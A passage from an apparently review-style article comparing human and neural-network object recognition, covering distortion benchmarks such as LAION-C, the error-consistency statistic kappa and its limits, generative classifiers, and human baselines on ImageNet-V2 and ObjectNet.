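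The team suspects that when stickers or shapes hide nine tenths of an object, the models use what remains of the background, such as a patch of water around a boat. The answer is still correct, but using the background is a different skill from recognizing a boat, and it would fail for a boat on a trailer.

Training may also have prepared some models for covered pictures. The two best classifiers overall, both from the EVA family, were trained by masked image modelling, which hides parts of a picture and has the network predict a description of what is missing. EVA had therefore encountered hidden patches in training, even if the web contains few photographs covered in stickers. This cannot be the full explanation, because the large version of BEiT v2 was also trained this way, and it beat the best person on Stickers with 43.8% but got only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

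For Luminance Checkerboard, the team suggests that transformers benefit from processing an image patch by patch, which would let them handle light and dark cells separately. The input format may also matter. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, so it has access to faint differences within a nearly black cell that a person has trouble seeing next to a glaring white one.

### What the comparison leaves open

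The long viewing time answers the most obvious objection to the 2021 results, that people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The objection was serious because viewing time can affect the comparison. In *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses*, Ollikka et al. (2025) found that people lost their lead over networks on photographs of such objects when viewing time was short. In 2.5 seconds, an observer can look at several parts of a picture and reconsider a first impression. Observers, unlike the models, could also get used to a distortion over some 300 trials, which makes the models' lead on three distortions more impressive.

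Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in AI evaluations need more rigor and transparency, and the "best human observer" in *LAION-C* illustrates why. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best observer's overall score of 55.2% is an average of different people's top scores. About six people judged each distortion, whereas the best classifier was chosen from a much larger field and also changes from one distortion to the next. The strongest single classifier, the larger EVA model, averaged 67.5%, still well above both human figures.

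Comparing only the best performers also hides how much models vary. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. A medium-sized transformer trained on 2 billion web images averaged 36.4%, less than the average person. A similar transformer trained on the larger, 14-million-image version of ImageNet averaged 47.1%, although it also cuts images into finer patches, so the comparison is not clean. The two EVA models trained on only 30 and 38 million images, but the descriptions they learned to predict came from CLIP-type models with web-scale training. So web-scale training alone does not make a model good at handling these distortions.

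The overall averages depend on how the team set the difficulty. They adjusted each distortion so that, at the strongest level, either people or ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer, could only guess. The averages would be different if they had calibrated against a stronger model or chosen four distortions that cover the object instead of two. The scores for individual distortions are more informative, but the selection of distortions still works against the models, because the team chose them from a larger pool after finding that models coped well with the simpler ones. That selection would partly explain a human lead on LAION-C, but it can't explain a model lead.

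To check whether the distorted pictures could be classified at all, the team took a large transformer trained with CLIP and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on Glitched, with almost no loss on clean photographs. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The model also improved on Stickers and Geometric Shapes, but the size of those gains is uncertain because the published scores by level do not match the published averages. Most of the distorted pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the category, although the team warns that the retrained model probably uses cues that people do not.

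The retraining is also indirect evidence of how rare these distortions are in the training data, and arguably better evidence than the FID. A model that had already trained on many images with vertical lines should not gain 42 points from training on more. The same model gained only about 10 points on Luminance Checkerboard, from 88.2% to 97.8%, so either that distortion was more familiar or what the model had learned from other images transferred unusually well.

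Overlap with the training data can therefore explain part of the web-trained models' success on older tests, but probably not most of it. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, meaning that about five out of six pairs of models were in the same order on both. If the ImageNet-C scores had mainly reflected which models had seen the corruptions before, their correlation with scores on distortions that hardly any model had seen should have been weaker. It is still unknown how many points the overlap adds, because nobody has compared common and rare distortions that are equally hard for people.

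Few researchers seem to have used the benchmark. Scores for the successors to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, do not appear to have been published. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses LAION-C to test a method that lets a medium-sized transformer adjust to a distortion while it is running, but stops at the third of the five strengths because the distortions are so difficult. Most comparisons with people still use the 2021 image sets, including those by Xu and colleagues and Chang Ortega and colleagues in 2026.

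## Whether people and models fail on the same images

Accuracy measures how many images an observer gets right, but not which ones. A person and a network could each recognize 80% of a set of blurred photographs but miss mostly different ones, which would suggest that they recognize objects in different ways. To check for this, researchers have to show both the same images and compare their answers image by image.

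### Error consistency

The usual measure is error consistency, written κ (kappa). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for how well two raters agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is the share they would reach by chance if their errors had nothing to do with each other. For accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is

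p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The formula subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone because accurate observers agree on most images. Two observers who are each right on 95% of images agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never miss the same one.

Suppose that a person and a model classify the same 1,000 images. The person gets 80% right, the model gets 90% right, and 60 of their errors fall on the same images:

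| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 760 | 40 |
| Person wrong | 140 | 60 |

With accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, the person and the model would be expected to agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the images. Both are right on 760 of the 1,000 images and both are wrong on 60, so their observed agreement is 0.82 and κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 20 images, and κ would be 0. A negative κ means that they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

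In this example κ cannot reach 1, because even if the person had missed every image that the model missed, they would also have missed 100 that the model got right. The observed agreement would then be 0.90 and κ about 0.62. With the same person, a model with 95% accuracy could reach only 0.35, and a model that makes no errors always has a κ of 0. So once a model is more accurate than people, every further improvement in its accuracy lowers the highest κ it can reach.

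κ also depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network labels it an oven, that counts as agreement.

Two observers can have a high κ and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Observers with similar strategies must make similar errors, so a low κ is stronger evidence that strategies differ than a high κ is that they match, provided that the two accuracies allow a high κ.

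### Networks agree mostly with other networks

For their first test, Geirhos and colleagues reused human answers from the 2018 texture experiments, in which ten observers had classified 1,280 cue-conflict hybrids (such as the cat with elephant skin), 160 outline drawings and 160 silhouettes. They compared these answers with those of sixteen CNNs trained on ImageNet.

On the hybrids, κ averaged 0.331 between two people. It was 0.068, hardly above chance, between a person and a ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012. κ was far higher between two networks than between a person and a network, and in all three experiments it was also higher than between two people. The highest value, 0.793, was between ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, although they have 18 and 121 layers and connect them differently.

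The team also tested CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the visual areas of the primate brain. At the time, it ranked first on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks match brain recordings and behaviour. Its κ was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with the purely feedforward ResNet-50. Adding recurrence was therefore not enough to make a network's errors humanlike.

Silhouettes were an exception, in that the errors of networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more humanlike. The hybrids and outline drawings showed no such trend, and on ordinary photographs the errors of more accurate networks were less humanlike.

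The value of 0.068 is low partly because people and CNNs differ so much in accuracy on the hybrids. Only the shape counts as the correct answer, so people are usually right and ImageNet-trained CNNs usually wrong. If, for illustration, a person named the shape in 80% of the hybrids and a network in 20%, their κ could not exceed 0.12, however well their errors matched. On silhouettes, where people averaged 75% and the CNNs 54%, κ could reach 0.56. The result for the hybrids therefore partly repeats the texture finding. Differences in accuracy do not explain the close agreement among the CNNs, because a κ of 0.7 or more is possible only between observers with similar accuracies.

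### Where better models became more humanlike

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 sets of images. They computed κ separately for each person and each strength of distortion, then averaged the results. Pooling the different strengths would have inflated κ, because people and models both do well on weak distortions and badly on strong ones.

On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, hybrids and blurred images, more accurate models made more humanlike errors, and accuracy predicted κ almost perfectly. On sketches, a few models with large training sets, including CLIP, agreed more with people than with standard networks, which no earlier model had done. On the other twelve image sets, which include noise, low contrast, rotation and eidolons, more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors.

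The split matches the one in accuracy, where people were still ahead of the best models on the first five sets but not on the other twelve. The limits on κ would produce some of this pattern by themselves. As a model improves, its highest possible κ rises if it is less accurate than people, because the gap in accuracy narrows, and falls if it is already more accurate, because the gap widens. It is therefore unclear from the averages how much of the split reflects a difference in how models process sketches and noise.

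These results are better evidence that a more accurate model can make less humanlike errors, since Noisy Student, the most accurate model, had a much lower κ than CLIP.

Why do such different networks make the same errors? Geirhos and colleagues suspected the training data. A dataset such as ImageNet offers many shortcuts, meaning cues that happen to predict the label there but are not part of what makes something a cat or a car. Networks that train on the same pictures may learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. This leads to two predictions, and the team found support for both:

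- Two copies of one architecture should agree less if they train on different data (ordinary ImageNet and a version with altered textures) than two different architectures that train on the same data.
- A ResNet-50 should agree more with a vision transformer, which is flexible enough to learn the same shortcuts, than with BagNet-9, a CNN that can use only tiny patches of the image.

On the six invented distortions of *LAION-C*, κ between models and people was again low. The paper gives its range as 0 to 0.4 in the main text but 0.15 to 0.45 in the appendix. The team concluded that the best models outperform people by using "super-human strategies", including relying on cues from the background.

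That may be right, but these κ values are weak evidence for it. Only one student classified each picture, so there is no κ between two people for comparison, and both ranges extend above the 0.331 that two people reached on the hybrids. The large gap in accuracy also limits κ. On Geometric Shapes, the average person got 34.3% right and the best classifier 81.0%, so κ could be at most about 0.22. On the other hand, the description of the method suggests that the team calculated κ over all the answers together instead of separately for each distortion strength. This would raise κ, because both people and models fail mostly on the stronger distortions.

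### What a value of κ means, and how precise it is

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, gave κ a more concrete meaning. Imagine two observers with the same accuracy. On a share c of the images, the second copies the first, and is right or wrong whenever the first is. On the rest, the second answers independently. If e is their expected agreement, they agree on all of the copied images and on a share e of the others, so

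κ = (c + (1 − c)e − e) / (1 − e) = c

A model would get a κ of 0.3 if it copied 30% of a person's answers and chose the rest independently of that person. This comparison illustrates how large a given κ is, though models don't actually copy people's answers.

When the person and the model have different accuracies, κ also depends on the size of that difference. In the example with 1,000 images, a κ of 0.31 corresponds to a model that copies 25% of the person's answers, or to a person who copies 44% of the model's. But if people are right on exactly half of the images, κ equals the share of their answers that the model copies, whatever the model's own accuracy.

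Accuracies often differed in the 2021 data. Klein and colleagues point out that the people in those experiments were closer in accuracy to each other than to the models, so accuracy alone would lead one to expect a higher κ between people than between people and models.

They were also concerned about precision, because most earlier studies had reported κ without a margin of error. They estimated one by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, until the new sample was as large as the original, then recomputed κ, and did this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of results is the confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, and wider for observers who were almost always right or almost always wrong. A width of 0.2 is roughly the whole difference between people and machines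 in the 2021 study, where each condition had between 160 and 640 images.

The 2021 averages combine many conditions, so they are more precise than the result from any single one. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the entire calculation, the main conclusion held: people agree with each other more than any of the 52 models agrees with people. The order of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data can't separate models with similar scores. They can separate a good model from a poor one, because the ranking as a whole was fairly stable. The Kendall correlation between the original and resampled versions was 0.88, which means that about 94 of every 100 pairs of models kept their order.

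The same problem affects Brain-Score, which uses these human data for part of its ranking. A CLIP-trained vision transformer came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second. The team estimated these intervals under simplifying assumptions because nobody had stored the models' individual answers.

For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and images hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and in any case below 90%. Few of the comparisons between people and networks include that many trials per observer for a single distortion.

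### Matching distortions by how hard people find them

Averages over all distortions can also hide differences between mild and severe ones. Xu and colleagues therefore used their scale of human difficulty to divide 14 of the image sets from 2021 into mild (near-OOD) and severe (far-OOD) conditions, leaving out conditions where people could only guess. They compared 31 models from three families: CNNs, ViTs, and models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP.

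Alongside κ, they measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong label to images they both get wrong, again corrected for chance. They divided each model's scores by the scores for two people under the same condition, so a ratio of 1 would mean the model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

On mild distortions, CNNs and CLIP-type models were closer to people than ViTs were. On severe ones, ViTs and CLIP-type models were closer to people than CNNs were, and the CNNs' κ fell almost to zero under strong blur and noise. (The paper's introduction swaps CNNs and ViTs, but its results and abstract both support the order given here.) No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

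On mildly distorted images, people tended to miss the same pictures as one another and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mild distortion can make a picture resemble the same wrong object to several people. As distortions became more severe, people's agreement on the wrong answer fell faster than κ. At very low contrast, for example, they still largely agreed on which pictures were unrecognizable, but not on what to call them.

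Xu and colleagues propose that CNNs lose their advantage over ViTs under severe distortions because these remove fine detail, which CNNs depend on more than ViTs do. They suggest that mild distortions leave both shape and texture partly intact, so a network that relies on texture can still answer as people do, and people may also use some texture. They did not test this explanation directly.

The differences in κ may also reflect differences in accuracy. The method matches conditions by human difficulty, but the models' own accuracies still vary, and dividing by the human score does not correct for that. On easy images, ViTs were often more accurate than CNNs and so could be further above people. On strong blur and noise, CNNs were far less accurate than people. In each case, the family with the less humanlike accuracy would have a lower maximum κ. Misclassification agreement is less affected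 by accuracy, and it was also very low for CNNs on severe distortions, so their failure there is probably not just an artefact of κ. But this agreement could be low simply because CNNs give the same few labels to most badly distorted pictures, as ResNet-152 did with "bottle" in 2018, and so rarely make the same mistake as a person.

The high scores of the CLIP-type models are harder to explain, because these models were trained on far more images than most of the others. Architecture still seems to have an effect within that family, because CLIP-type models that process images with a CNN were closer to people on mild distortions than on severe ones, as ordinary CNNs were.

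### Recognizing pictures with an image generator

All of the models so far are discriminative, which means they learn to go from an image to a label or a caption. A generative model learns what images look like, usually to produce new ones. Some vision scientists believe the brain recognizes things in a partly generative way, by working out what in the world could have caused the pattern of light on the retina. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, but for a long time no generative model could recognize ordinary photographs well enough to test it.

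Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found a way to do so with programs that generate pictures from text. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture that fits a description. To classify a test image, the procedure is:

1. Add random noise to the image.
2. Have the model remove the noise sixteen times, each time with a different description, such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a clock".
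3. Measure how far each reconstruction is from the original image, averaged over many samples and levels of noise.
4. Choose the category with the smallest distance.

If the image shows a dog, the description "dog" should help the model to restore it. As a formula, the chosen label y is the one that minimizes the average of

w_t ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

where x is the original image, x_t is the image with an amount of noise t, x̃ is the reconstruction, and w_t is a weight that decides how much each noise level counts. A third generator, Parti, works differently and can calculate directly how probable an image is under each description.

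None of the three had trained as a classifier. Yet Imagen reached a κ of 0.31 with people over the 17 image sets, the highest value until then:

| Model | Type | κ with people | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 0.31 | 99% |
| CLIP | Discriminative | 0.28 | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 0.26 | 93% |
| ViT-22B | Discriminative | 0.26 | 87% |
| Parti | Generative | 0.23 | 92% |
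| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 0.21 | 21% |

On the cue-conflict hybrids, the generative models made errors more like people's than like the discriminative models'. Some image generators could also redraw the duck-rabbit figure as either animal, with each facing the way people see it. But all three classifiers did much worse than people on rotated images, and Imagen also did badly on images that keep only fine edges.

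The table only weakly supports the generative theory. Stable Diffusion and Parti had lower κ values than CLIP. Imagen's κ was 0.03 higher than CLIP's, which is too little to trust given how poorly the same human data separate neighbouring models.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, then found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. Jaini and colleagues had used only the first stage of Imagen, which works at 64 × 64 pixels, so they had to shrink every test image. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. Wolff and colleagues therefore took an ordinary CLIP model, left its weights unchanged, and shrank or blurred its test images:

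| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP model, normal images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP model, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP model, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| Average person | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring the images raised the CLIP model's κ above Imagen's and halved the remaining gap between the best model and people. It also raised κ for almost every other model tested. The generative objective is therefore not needed to explain Imagen's κ.

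It is less clear that this settles the question of shape bias. Jaini and colleagues tested Parti on images of 256 × 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion on images of 512 × 512, so neither model lost detail through shrinking, yet both had a shape bias above 90%. Both models compress images internally, which might have a similar effect, but the experiments with CLIP do not test that.

Wolff and colleagues suggest that blurring helps because it removes detail that CLIP can normally access but that never reaches a person's visual cortex. The eye's optics blur the image slightly, and the nervous system then filters it further. People are relatively insensitive to fine detail when they see an image for only 200 ms, and a filter built from measurements of human sensitivity at that duration gave a κ of 0.365, almost the same as the best blur. If this explanation is right, a different filter should work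 best at longer viewing times, which they did not test.

Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, which raises the limit on κ. But matching human accuracy cannot by itself explain why κ rose. If the 90% model in the earlier example got another 100 images wrong at random, it would match the person's accuracy exactly, but its κ would fall from 0.31 to about 0.22, because most of the new errors would be on images that the person got right. For κ to rise, the errors that blurring adds must be mostly on images that people also find hard.

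Wolff and colleagues calculated how high κ could go on this benchmark if a model's answers were chosen with full knowledge of the human ones. The highest possible κ is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A model could exceed the κ of 0.43 between people because each person makes some errors that most others don't, whereas an ideal model could follow the majority. A model with human accuracy therefore has considerable room to become more consistent with people, but no model can be both nearly perfect on these images and highly consistent with people.

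### Between generative and discriminative training

Chang Ortega and colleagues, who varied only the training objective, could isolate the effect of generative training better than a comparison of Imagen with CLIP can. They used a type of network that can learn in both ways. The network gives each label a score, as an ordinary classifier does. The differences between the scores determine how probable each label is for a given image, while their overall level indicates how plausible the image itself is. Together these give

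log p(image, label) = log p(label | image) + log p(image)

Discriminative training increases only the first term on the right, and generative training only the second. A weight α mixes the two objectives, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training.

On distorted images, κ was highest when α was about 0.5 to 0.6. The best α also lay between the extremes in five other comparisons with people. For example, it was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture that people mark as informative, and about 0.8 for matching how people's answers to ambiguous pictures spread across labels.

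The low κ at the generative end means little, because a purely generative network isn't trained to assign labels. More interestingly, adding some generative training to a discriminative network made its errors more humanlike. Given the work on Imagen, loss of fine detail could also explain this, because the networks trained on compressed ImageNet pictures. Chang Ortega and colleagues tested a model that used the same compression without the mixed training, and it did worse than the mixed networks. However, they did not hold accuracy fixed, so part of the peak may come from networks whose accuracy happened to be closer to that of people.

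Even the best of these networks had a lower κ than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which were trained on far more images and on text. The best network's shape bias was close to 70%, well above that of a standard ResNet-50 but far below people's 96%.

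## Human and model accuracy on new collections of photographs

Besides images with artificial changes such as noise or stickers, networks can also fail on sharp, ordinary photographs taken differently from the training pictures, such as one of a hammer lying on a bed. Researchers test for this by collecting new photographs of familiar categories and comparing accuracy on the old and new sets. They have also measured human accuracy on two of the new sets, ImageNet-V2, which repeats ImageNet's original collection process as closely as possible, and ObjectNet, which deliberately departs from it.

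### Collecting ImageNet a second time

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-V2 by following ImageNet's original procedure for finding and labelling photographs. Even the best models were about 11 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on the old ones. The new photographs might simply have been harder, and testing people on them was one way to find out.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, compared human and model accuracy using five people, all of whom co-wrote the paper. The main obstacle was the list of 1,000 categories. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) says it is infeasible for untrained annotators to choose from the whole list. The five therefore practised on 3,000 photographs from the original ImageNet, with extra exercises on groups they found hard, such as terriers, monkeys, and marmots and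 beavers. They also wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart and asked a dog-show judge about difficult breeds.

For the test, the participants labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together. They could search the list, consult the guide and look at 100 training pictures of every category. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and up to 40 minutes on the hardest. The result therefore measures what people can do with time and reference material, unlike the 200 ms experiments.

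Scoring was also a problem because many photographs show several things on the list. One photograph officially labeled "picket fence" also shows a bridegroom in front of the fence. The usual scoring accepts only the official label, so it would count "groom" as an error. To correct this, three of the five participants reviewed 182,597 answers that 72 models had given to 40,683 photographs. Any answer they marked right then counted as correct. After the test, all five judged the human answers in the same way. These were mixed with models' answers, and the participants had no access to their own.

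Here are the accuracies in percent, for all categories and for the 590 categories of inanimate objects:

| Observer | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet, objects | ImageNet-V2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
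| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Over all categories, no person's score changed by more than a point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. These models include FixRes, the best one, which had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. With 1,000 pictures per set, each person's difference has a margin of error of about 2 points, so people may have lost a little accuracy, but much less than the models did.

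The human scores are probably somewhat too high. The people who took the test also decided which answers were right, so an answer based on a mistake in their shared guide would be marked correct. Three of them had also seen the test pictures and labels before, although they then avoided them for six months. Persons D and E had not seen them, and both did at least as well as FixRes on each set. Neither problem should favour one set over the other, so the comparison between old and new pictures is more reliable than the scores themselves.

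Part of the original 11-point drop comes from scoring each picture against a single label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels for about 48% of the pictures in ImageNet-V2. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial portion of the drop to ImageNet-V2's larger share of such pictures. But when Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label, the models' accuracy still fell by 5 to 8 points.

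### Dog breeds and wrong labels

The five people averaged 95.2% accuracy across all 1,000 categories of the original ImageNet, about the same as the FixRes model. On the object categories alone, they averaged 98.4% and FixRes 95.0%. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

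When a test includes 118 kinds of dog, human accuracy depends partly on how long the participants studied the breeds. Even experts may be unable to identify a mixed-breed dog from a photograph. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier attempt to correct the labels, gave the original label an extra vote on pictures of animals, because identifying them often requires an expert.

The 2020 study also weakens the well-known claims of "superhuman" accuracy from 2015. The human baseline at that time came from one person, who labelled 1,500 pictures with five guesses for each. The five people in the 2020 study had more training, and the scoring accepted any valid label. All five did better than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points.

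Wrong labels affect objects as well as animals. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the pictures had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on ImageNet's list of categories.

These errors affect some accuracy scores more than others, because a model trained on ImageNet's labels can learn patterns in them, such as which of two near-synonyms is usually used. When Volkov and colleagues switched to the corrected labels, the accuracy of one such model, EVA-02, stayed at about 91%, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. People who have not studied ImageNet are presumably in a similar position to GPT-5.4, so the official labels probably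 understate their accuracy more than that of ImageNet-trained models. However, the study did not test people in this way.

Careful relabelling does not settle every case. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled pictures in 625 ImageNet categories, then rechecked pictures where GPT-4o disagreed with them. In about half of these, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The share of pictures with several valid labels also depends on how hard annotators look for small objects. Kisel and colleagues counted 14.9% in the labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*, less than half the share in their own labels.

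By 2022, the best models scored over 97% on ImageNet when any valid label counted, about the same as Person E. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined their remaining mistakes and found that nearly half of these supposed mistakes were correct answers, while about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. At this level, overall accuracy can no longer show whether people or models are better, because label errors are as large as the difference between them. The obvious mistakes are still informative, since a person would probably have avoided them.

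### A hammer on the bed

ImageNet's photographs come largely from photo-sharing sites, so they tend to show things in their usual places and from flattering angles. To find out how much models relied on this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. An app gave each worker an object to find and randomly assigned one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. An animated box on the phone's screen demonstrated the pose, but the app did not show a picture of the object, to avoid influencing which mug or chair the worker picked.

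The team rejected almost half of the 95,824 photographs, often because workers had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The remaining 50,000 cover 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. The licence forbids training models on them.

Six models from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures of the 113 shared categories than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 recognized only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures. The team then made a one-time exception to its rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on some of the pictures. Eight pictures per category raised its accuracy to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On other datasets, eight pictures had typically added about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues concluded that ObjectNet was hard because of its variety of poses and places, not because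 its pictures shared some peculiarity. That is plausible, but retraining only the last layer could not teach the network new visual features.

The human baseline is much less reliable than the one for ImageNet-V2. Seven annotators said which objects were present in a scene, with about 95% accuracy. Barbu and colleagues call this figure preliminary and give little detail about the test. The annotators' task may also have been easier than the models', because a person who can list several objects is more likely to include the right one. In 2019 the models were so far behind that these problems hardly affected the comparison.

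Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the ObjectNet test did not separate recognizing an object from finding it. ImageNet pictures mostly show a single object, but ObjectNet pictures often show a cluttered room. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the categories the two datasets share, and tested six models on only the contents of the boxes.

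The models' accuracy on cropped pictures was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures. This probably understates the benefit of cropping, because Borji's code gave lower scores on whole pictures than theirs had. When Borji used the same code for whole and cropped pictures, cropping added 20 to 30 points. In one case, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping. Borji estimated that adding even 25 points to the best published result would still leave accuracy lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

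The crops also show models which object to identify and where it is, help that the seven annotators did not get. They are a good test of whether a model can recognize an object once it has been found, but people would need the same crops for a fair comparison. On ImageNet, cropping has the opposite effect. When Volkov and colleagues cropped pictures to the largest labelled object, all eight models they tested lost between 6 and 11 points, though partly because the scoring became stricter. This fits the idea that familiar surroundings help models on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

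### Which change caused the failures?

New photographs test models on the kinds of changes that occur in use, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which distortions matter. The drawback is that many things change at once. ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in the objects' pose, room and viewing angle, but also in cameras, indoor lighting and choice of objects.

Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of room, angle and rotation, the three factors they had controlled. For each category, they ranked the rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all categories. They did the same for angles and rotations. The gap in accuracy between best and worst was 15 points for rooms, 15 for angles and 20 for rotations. The team concluded that all three factors mattered and together explained much of the drop in accuracy.

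Ranking rooms by accuracy, as this analysis does, produces a gap in a small sample even if the room makes no difference. A shared category has about 164 pictures, or 41 per room. If accuracy were really 30% in every room, chance alone would put the best room about 15 points above the worst on average. For the three angles, the gap would be about 10 points. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that the room mattered at all. Because the app assigned the conditions at random, one could improve the analysis by picking the best room for each category using half of the pictures and measuring the gap on the other half.

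ImageNet-V2 is even less useful for finding causes, since Recht and colleagues were trying not to change anything. Human scores stayed the same, which shows that whatever did change makes little difference to people, but researchers can't tell from those scores what changed. To find the cause of a failure, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, as later experiments with unusual poses do.

### Scores of recent models

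Models have improved far more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-V2. The highest published ObjectNet score appears to be 88.2%, which Bolya, Huang and colleagues report in *Perception Encoder* (2025) for a CLIP-type model from Meta. The model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images and then on 22 million videos. Google's SigLIP 2 scores 88.0%. The self-supervised model in *DINOv3* (2025) scores slightly below the *Perception Encoder* model and 13 points above its own predecessor.

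These figures are for the 113 shared categories. The *Perception Encoder* model scored 85.4% on ImageNet, so the 40-point drop seen in 2019 has disappeared. The two scores cover different categories, but the shared ones were, if anything, slightly harder than average for 2019 models.

On ImageNet-V2, the same model scored 80.2%. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, had already reached 80.7%, and *DINOv3* reports nearly the same accuracy as *Perception Encoder* and SigLIP 2. The *Perception Encoder* model still scores about 5 points lower on the new set than on the old one when only one label per picture is accepted. Accepting every valid label, as Shankar and colleagues did, might reduce the gap to only a few points. Nobody seems to have scored these newer models and people on the same corrected labels.

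It is also uncertain how far people still lead models on ObjectNet. The preliminary human figure of 95% is 7 points above the best model's score on the shared categories, but that gap is too small to interpret because people and models did different tasks. On all 313 categories, the *Perception Encoder* model scored 79.0%, 16 points below the human figure. That gap is harder to explain by the difference in tasks, so people probably still lead on the full set.

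Wrong labels could account for some of what remains. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the corrected labels in 5.3% of cases on ImageNet and with the official labels in 9.0% of cases on ObjectNet. They attributed the excess to label errors, which gives at least 436 wrong labels among the 18,574 pictures, or about 2%. But this assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which is what ObjectNet was built to test. If they make more mistakes on ObjectNet, the true number of wrong labels could be lower.

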